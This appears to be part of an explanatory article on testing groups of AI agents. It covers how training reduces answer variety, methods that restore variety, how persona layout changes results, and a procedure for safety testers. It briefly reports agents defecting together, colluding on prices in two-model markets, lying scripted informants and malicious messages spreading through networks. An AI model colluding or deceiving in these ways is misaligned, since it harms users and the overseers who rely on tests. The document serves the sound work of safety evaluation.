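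Testers can also put a different random number in each agent's prompt, but the model must still turn it into a choice and may ignore it. Suppose the options are yes, no and undecided, with target shares of 60, 30 and 10 percent. A safer method is to have the software draw a number from 0 to 1 and assign "yes" below 0.6, "no" from 0.6 to 0.9 and "undecided" above that. The shares will then be right on average, but only because the tester already knew them. Random text alone does less. Inserting it every 30 rounds was one of the interventions that failed to restore sensible variety in the conversations Kong and colleagues studied.

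### Rewarding answers that differ

Developers can also change post-training so that it reduces the variety of a model's answers less. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) introduces DivPO, which changes the pairs of answers used in preference training. Ordinary training typically favors the answer with the highest reward. DivPO sets a minimum reward and favors the answer above it that differs most from the model's other answers. It trains against the answer below the minimum that differs least from the others.

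Suppose a model writes three metaphors comparing time to a river, with rewards of 9.0, 8.8 and 8.7, and one comparing it to a sandwich, with a reward of 8.0. With a threshold of 7.5, DivPO favors the sandwich metaphor. The method gives up some reward for variety, and the threshold limits how much. At a threshold of 8.5, the sandwich metaphor would no longer qualify.

DARLING applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning by rewarding answers both for quality and for differing from the model's other attempts. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested it on competition mathematics, using models with 4 and 14 billion parameters. Compared with a standard method, DARLING raised the chance of solving a problem in one attempt by 3.5 percentage points for the smaller model and 1.9 for the larger. It raised the chance of solving a problem at least once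 in 128 attempts by 7.6 and 10.2 points, respectively. Rewarding variety did not reduce accuracy here, probably because trying different approaches helps a model find correct solutions.

*PRISM* (2026) introduces a training method, unrelated to the dataset of the same name, that teaches a model to produce different answers on demand. This method, too, preserved variety during later reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. These gains show that training can change the approaches a model tries as well as its wording. But mathematics problems have correct answers, so the gains may not extend to tasks without them, such as simulating a voter's opinion.

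A reward for being different also aims at the wrong frequencies. In the earlier example, 70 percent of people obey a new rule, 25 percent complain and 5 percent evade it. The chance that two random people respond differently is:

1 − (0.70² + 0.25² + 0.05²) = 0.445

If a third of the agents gave each response, this chance would be 0.667, the highest possible with three responses. Training that rewards agents only for responding differently from each other would therefore push the share of evaders from 5 percent toward 33 percent. That could be useful in a stress test, which needs rare behavior, but it would make a forecast useless.

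### Training on what people did

Training on human choices has a better target. A standard way to do this is to score the model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to each person's actual choice. For the same rule, the average score is:

0.70 · log p₁ + 0.25 · log p₂ + 0.05 · log p₃

A model that predicts "obey" 98 percent of the time and the other two responses 1 percent each scores −1.40. Equal thirds score −1.10, and the true shares score −0.75, the best possible result. This kind of training therefore penalizes a model for producing rare responses too seldom or too often. But the model reproduces only the variety in its data, which may be why Olmo 3 lost so much variety when it learned from the worked solutions of only two other models.

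Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, fine-tuned a Llama model on more than 10 million choices that people made in 160 psychology experiments. The model predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than existing cognitive models, and it also predicted choices in some new tasks. It based these predictions on each person's real earlier choices. An agent in a simulation has to build on its own choices instead, so small errors can add up, and a tester would need to compare whole simulated games with human ones.

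A match on the average also doesn't guarantee a match for a particular group. *OdysSim* (2026) describes a family of models built to simulate human behavior. The paper reports that their training data over-represent English-language websites and Western cultures, and it advises treating the output as a baseline rather than a representative sample. A tester simulating Kenyan customers would need Kenyan data to check the spread.

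Some newer systems, called decision models, take a fixed set of options and directly return a probability for each. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten of them with eight language models on a survey of household spending, several economic games and a field experiment on the labor market. The best decision models came closer to human variation than the language models did in all three. They matched the most common human response as well as language models did in the survey, but less well in the games. They were also about ten times as fast as the fastest language model and sometimes over 100 times cheaper, which would make large simulated markets more affordable.

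### Using a model before post-training

Since post-training removes much of the variety, a tester could use the pretrained model instead. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes pretraining as teaching a model to simulate many characters, and post-training as selecting and refining one of them, the assistant. On this view, a pretrained model can play a voter without first playing an assistant.

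Pretrained models gave more varied answers in tests by Karouzos and colleagues and avoided caricature in tests by Grief-Albert and colleagues. But the models made the differences between social groups about 30 percent too small, so their variety doesn't match human frequencies either. They also give less varied answers when a prompt resembles a chatbot conversation, as Fortier and colleagues found with metaphors.

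Pretrained models are considerably harder to use in practice. A pretrained model continues a document, so when given a question it may write more questions or the next speaker's lines. The tester has to present the task as a document, such as an interview transcript, and stop the model at the end of each reply. Pretrained models are also less reliable than post-trained ones at voting in a fixed format or calling tools. They lack most of the training that makes deployed agents refuse harmful requests, so they are the wrong choice for testing how those agents will behave.

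Zhang and colleagues used verbalized sampling to recover about two-thirds of the pretrained model's diversity in creative writing, while keeping a model that follows instructions.

### Does the variety survive a conversation?

There is the least evidence on agents that interact. In the long conversations that Kong and colleagues studied, the discussion usually moved farthest from its starting point at moderate temperatures, rather than at the lowest or highest. Separate conversations still differed at a temperature of zero, because small early differences led to different histories. A tester who sees ten runs end differently therefore can't conclude that the agents within each run held varied views.

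Training for variety didn't reliably help in that study either, because the conversations broke down into different kinds of nonsense. The study tested one form of training on open-ended talk, though, and a reward that also measures quality, as DARLING's does, might work better. The charity conversations are more promising, because with verbalized sampling some simulated donors resisted or changed their minds, as people do. But each donor talked to only one persuader, so the experiment can't show whether 100 donors would keep their differences after reading one another's reasons.

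The table applies the three tests to each method. The entries on interaction are the least certain.

| Method | Changes choices? | Matches real frequencies? | Lasts through interaction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature | A little, often after the wording breaks down | No | Not reliably |
| Verbalized sampling | Yes | Closer for donations, uncertain elsewhere | In two-party conversations |
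| Rewards for variety | Yes, in mathematics | No, they favor equal shares | No in the one attempt with open-ended talk |
| Training on human behavior | Yes | Best for people and tasks like those in the data | Unknown for groups |
| Decision models | Yes | Closer on spread, weaker on typical choices in games | Need another model to write messages |
| Pretrained models | Yes | No, group differences are too small | Unknown |

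## How can testers find out whether a result depends on the population?

Testers can change the population and run the test again. They need to change more than the personas and models, because agents also respond to details most people would consider irrelevant, such as the layout of a prompt.

### Same persona, different layout

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other gets nothing. The researchers described the same character, a strategic player trying to maximize its payoff, as a paragraph, as a bulleted list and as a table, and ran each version 30 times.

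When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, those with bulleted personas cooperated 76 percentage points less often than those with personas in prose. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. A tester who checked only DeepSeek would have concluded that a persona's layout doesn't matter.

Interaction probably widened the gap in defection rates between agents with bulleted personas and agents with prose personas. The GPT-5.2 agents also played against an opponent that always cooperated, so they earned 3 points for cooperating and 5 for defecting. Agents with tabular personas earned 2 points more per round than agents with prose personas. This is the largest difference possible, so the tabular agents must have defected in practically every round and the prose agents in practically none. Agents with bulleted personas earned about 3.54 points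 per round, which means they defected in about 27 percent of rounds. The gap between bulleted and prose personas was therefore about 27 percentage points against an opponent that never retaliated, but 76 points when both players had the same persona and could retaliate.

Other changes mattered less. Describing the game in moral terms increased cooperation, while showing the history of play in a different format had little effect.

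Ye and colleagues also simulated a social network of 100 agents who argued about regulating AI. They fixed the agents' opinions, so the simulation measured only who interacted with whom. In the starting network with the fewest links between like-minded agents, 46 percent of interactions stayed within one side. In two networks with slightly more of these links, 54 percent did. A tester who asked whether most interactions stay within one side would therefore get opposite answers depending on the starting network. Showing agents ten posts at a time instead of five raised the share from 54 to 57 percent.

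Real social networks are clustered, so a result that changes with the amount of clustering may still hold for some networks. But if a result about people changes when a persona prompt is laid out differently, it comes from the prompt. For deployed agents, sensitivity to layout is itself a risk, because a customer who turns a paragraph of instructions into a list could make a cooperative agent defect.

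### Why one clean run is weak evidence

If harm occurs in a share h of all runs, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is:

(1 − h)ⁿ

If harm occurs in 30 percent of runs, a single run will look clean 70 percent of the time. Thirty clean runs are much better evidence, because even if harm occurred in only 10 percent of runs, all 30 would be clean only about 4 percent of the time. But all 30 runs share one design. A tester who repeats the prisoner's dilemma with prose personas, however many times, won't learn what happens with bulleted ones.

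Changing one setting at a time can also mislead, because the effect of one setting can depend on another. Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues ran 595 simulations of a social network with random combinations of seven settings, including the underlying model, the number of agents, the presence of a biased news account and whether agents could see their own earlier survey answers. Most runs used models fine-tuned on social media posts. With a Qwen model, consensus fell by 0.107 when agents couldn't see their earlier answers and by 0.004 when they could, on a scale where 1 is full agreement. With a model called Minitaur, it fell by 0.095 either way.

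Letting agents see their own answers also made those that changed their minds more likely to join the majority, but only in networks of 1,024 agents or more, so a tester using 64 agents would have missed the effect.

The underlying model explained 9 percent of the variance in how consensus changed, more than any other setting. The rest came mostly from chance or from combinations of settings. In 72 runs, Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues used Qwen without the extra fine-tuning. On two of the three survey questions, every agent in these runs started with the same opinion despite having different personas. Testers can learn little about how persuasion works from such a population, whatever the other settings.

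### What testers check now

Researchers often vary part of their design but neglect differences among their agents. Of the 21 studies that Wu and colleagues reviewed, 20 varied at least one design choice, although nine varied only one. Nine of the 21 asked questions whose answers depend heavily on differences among agents, such as where a tipping point lies. Only four of those compared both the average and the variance with real data. Three compared only the average, and two made no comparison.

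Wu and colleagues propose that if the agents' average matches people's but their spread is too small, researchers may describe the general pattern of the group's behavior. They should be cautious about percentages and shouldn't interpret any single agent's path. If the average is wrong too, the simulation may be useless for learning about people. In safety tests, even the general pattern can be wrong when the spread is too small, as it was with the ten identical depositors who never started a bank run.

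Wu and colleagues also advise researchers to look for studies that contradict their own. In one study of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 kept cooperating with partners that defected up to 30 percent of the time. In another, models never cooperated again after a partner defected. A tester who knew only one of these studies would be too confident about how agents respond to defection.

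Official guidance calls for testing agents in groups but gives little detail on which agents to include. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises companies to test agents together even when each has passed on its own. It also recommends testing across deployments that share models or tools. Its guidance on multi-agent stability doesn't specify how varied the agents should be. Commercial secrecy may also make companies reluctant to let others test their agents. Britain's AI Security Institute has taken part in agent tests with institutes from other countries, and reports that small changes in method can greatly affect the outcome.

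Most safety evaluations still examine models in isolation, according to Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026). The company and its partners offered up to $10 million for research on groups of agents. The call for proposals, Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, asks for ways to establish when a simulation's results should be trusted and for research on how risks change with a population's size and variety, so the funders evidently regard both as open problems.

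Anthropic varied the size and organization of its groups of Claude agents but ran each group on a single model. In its repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's score. Population size also affects results. Microsoft reports that even leading models such as GPT-5 struggled in networks larger than its simulated market, where a single malicious message could spread.

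### A procedure for testers

The following steps combine these recommendations with the methods of earlier experiments:

1. Name the reference population and estimate the share of each type. Define the harm and the highest acceptable rate before seeing any results.
2. Before the agents interact, ask each one privately what it would do, and repeat the question. Compare both the average and the spread with the reference population. If the spread is too small, change the population or limit the claim before paying for a full simulation.
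3. Let the agents interact, then measure again, and compare them with a control group that reconsiders without any contact.
4. Repeat the test with narrower and wider populations that have the same average. If harm rises as the spread grows, and the real population is more varied than the simulated one, the test probably understates the risk.
5. Try deliberately extreme populations, such as one where everybody is trusting or one where a few agents never give way. Some members can follow a script. Anthropic gave agents four scripted informants, one of whom lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 kept making the right decision about 85 percent of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 percent.
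6. Swap the underlying models while keeping the personas fixed, and separately vary the wording and layout of the prompts. With four models and four groups of personas, four of the 24 possible assignments are enough for every group to run on every model once.
7. Report the worst result and the results for each subgroup alongside the average, and list the settings that stayed the same throughout.

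### An example

Suppose a company has built an agent that buys and sells used goods. It counts a run as harmful if any user pays for an item that doesn't exist, and it will accept a harm rate of up to 2 percent. It runs 1,000 simulations with each of three populations:

| Population | Harmful runs | Harm rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies with similar personas | 10 | 1% | 0.5–1.8% |
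| One model with wider personas | 40 | 4% | 3.0–5.4% |
| Several models with wider personas | 120 | 12% | 10.1–14.2% |

The intervals don't overlap, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. With only 100 runs each, a difference between one harmful run and four could easily have been luck.

The tester may conclude that the harm rate depends on the population and that the 1 percent figure applies only to copies with similar personas. The agent meets the company's limit if it will trade only with such copies. It exceeds the limit if its users vary as much as the wider personas do, and exceeds it by a wide margin on an open market with a similar mix of models. The average of the three rates, 5.7 percent, does not apply to any of these deployments. The 12 percent rate is not an upper limit either, because an untested mixture could be worse.

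The tester cannot yet conclude that mixing models causes the harm. Suppose the mixture varied from run to run, and one cheap model took part in 200 of the 1,000 mixed runs, including 90 of the 120 harmful ones. The harm rate would then be 45 percent with the cheap model and 3.75 percent without it. The lower rate is about the same as the rate for one model with wider personas, so most of the extra harm is linked to the cheap model. Running a population of that model alone would help show whether harm also occurs among its own agents or only when they interact with other models.

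### Is this practical?

Every added population costs money, and small laboratories can't test them all. Ye and colleagues answer that the amount of testing should depend on the claim. A researcher looking for ideas needs only a few checks, while someone who recommends a policy needs many. A company that calls its product safe also needs many.

Rule-based agents, which follow simple formulas instead of running on a language model, can reduce the cost. Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell, in *Too human to model*, describe a standard model of how a new product spreads. At each step, an agent may adopt the product because of advertising, with probability p, or because of its neighbors, with probability q times the share s of neighbors who already have it. The total probability is:

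1 − (1 − p) · (1 − q · s)

With p = 0.01, q = 0.15 and half the neighbors already using the product, the formula gives an adoption probability of about 8.4 percent. A tester could replace the product with a scam, estimate p and q from a few runs with language-model agents, and give different agents different values. An ordinary computer can simulate thousands of such populations, and the tester can then rebuild those with the worst results using language models. Zeng and colleagues value rule-based models because anyone can see why an agent acted. But the formula leaves out what agents say to one another, so testers can't use it to find an unusually persuasive lie. A clean result can therefore help testers set priorities, but it doesn't justify skipping the full test.

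Testers can't try every mixture of agents, but they can test a random sample. Ten agents on five models can form 1,001 different mixtures, even before anyone assigns personas. The number of tests needed doesn't depend on the number of mixtures, even if that number is unlimited. If 5 percent of the plausible mixtures were harmful, 59 random draws would miss all of them less than 5 percent of the time, because 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.048. This works provided that the tester samples from a realistic range and runs each mixture often enough to expose its harm. It offers little protection against an attacker, who would choose the rare harmful mixture on purpose.

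Testing only pairs of models is a riskier shortcut. In Lee's pricing experiment, models colluded far more on average in the two-model markets than in the market with all four models.

The hardest objection is that some new situations have no human data. If the test represents deployed agents, the company can start with a small release and use its own logs. If it represents people, a modest survey or experiment may be enough to check the spread of answers or behavior. For answers that roughly follow a bell curve, a random sample of 100 people usually gives a standard deviation within about 14 percent of the true one. That is precise enough to detect the large shortfalls in spread found in many simulations. Wu and colleagues also recommend starting in areas that already have plenty of human data.

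Some situations are too dangerous or too unfamiliar to try on people. The tester can then only vary the population over a wide range. If the rate of harm stays below the limit throughout, the missing data on people matter less. If it ranges from 1 to 12 percent, the tester should report that range and say that the real rate is unknown.
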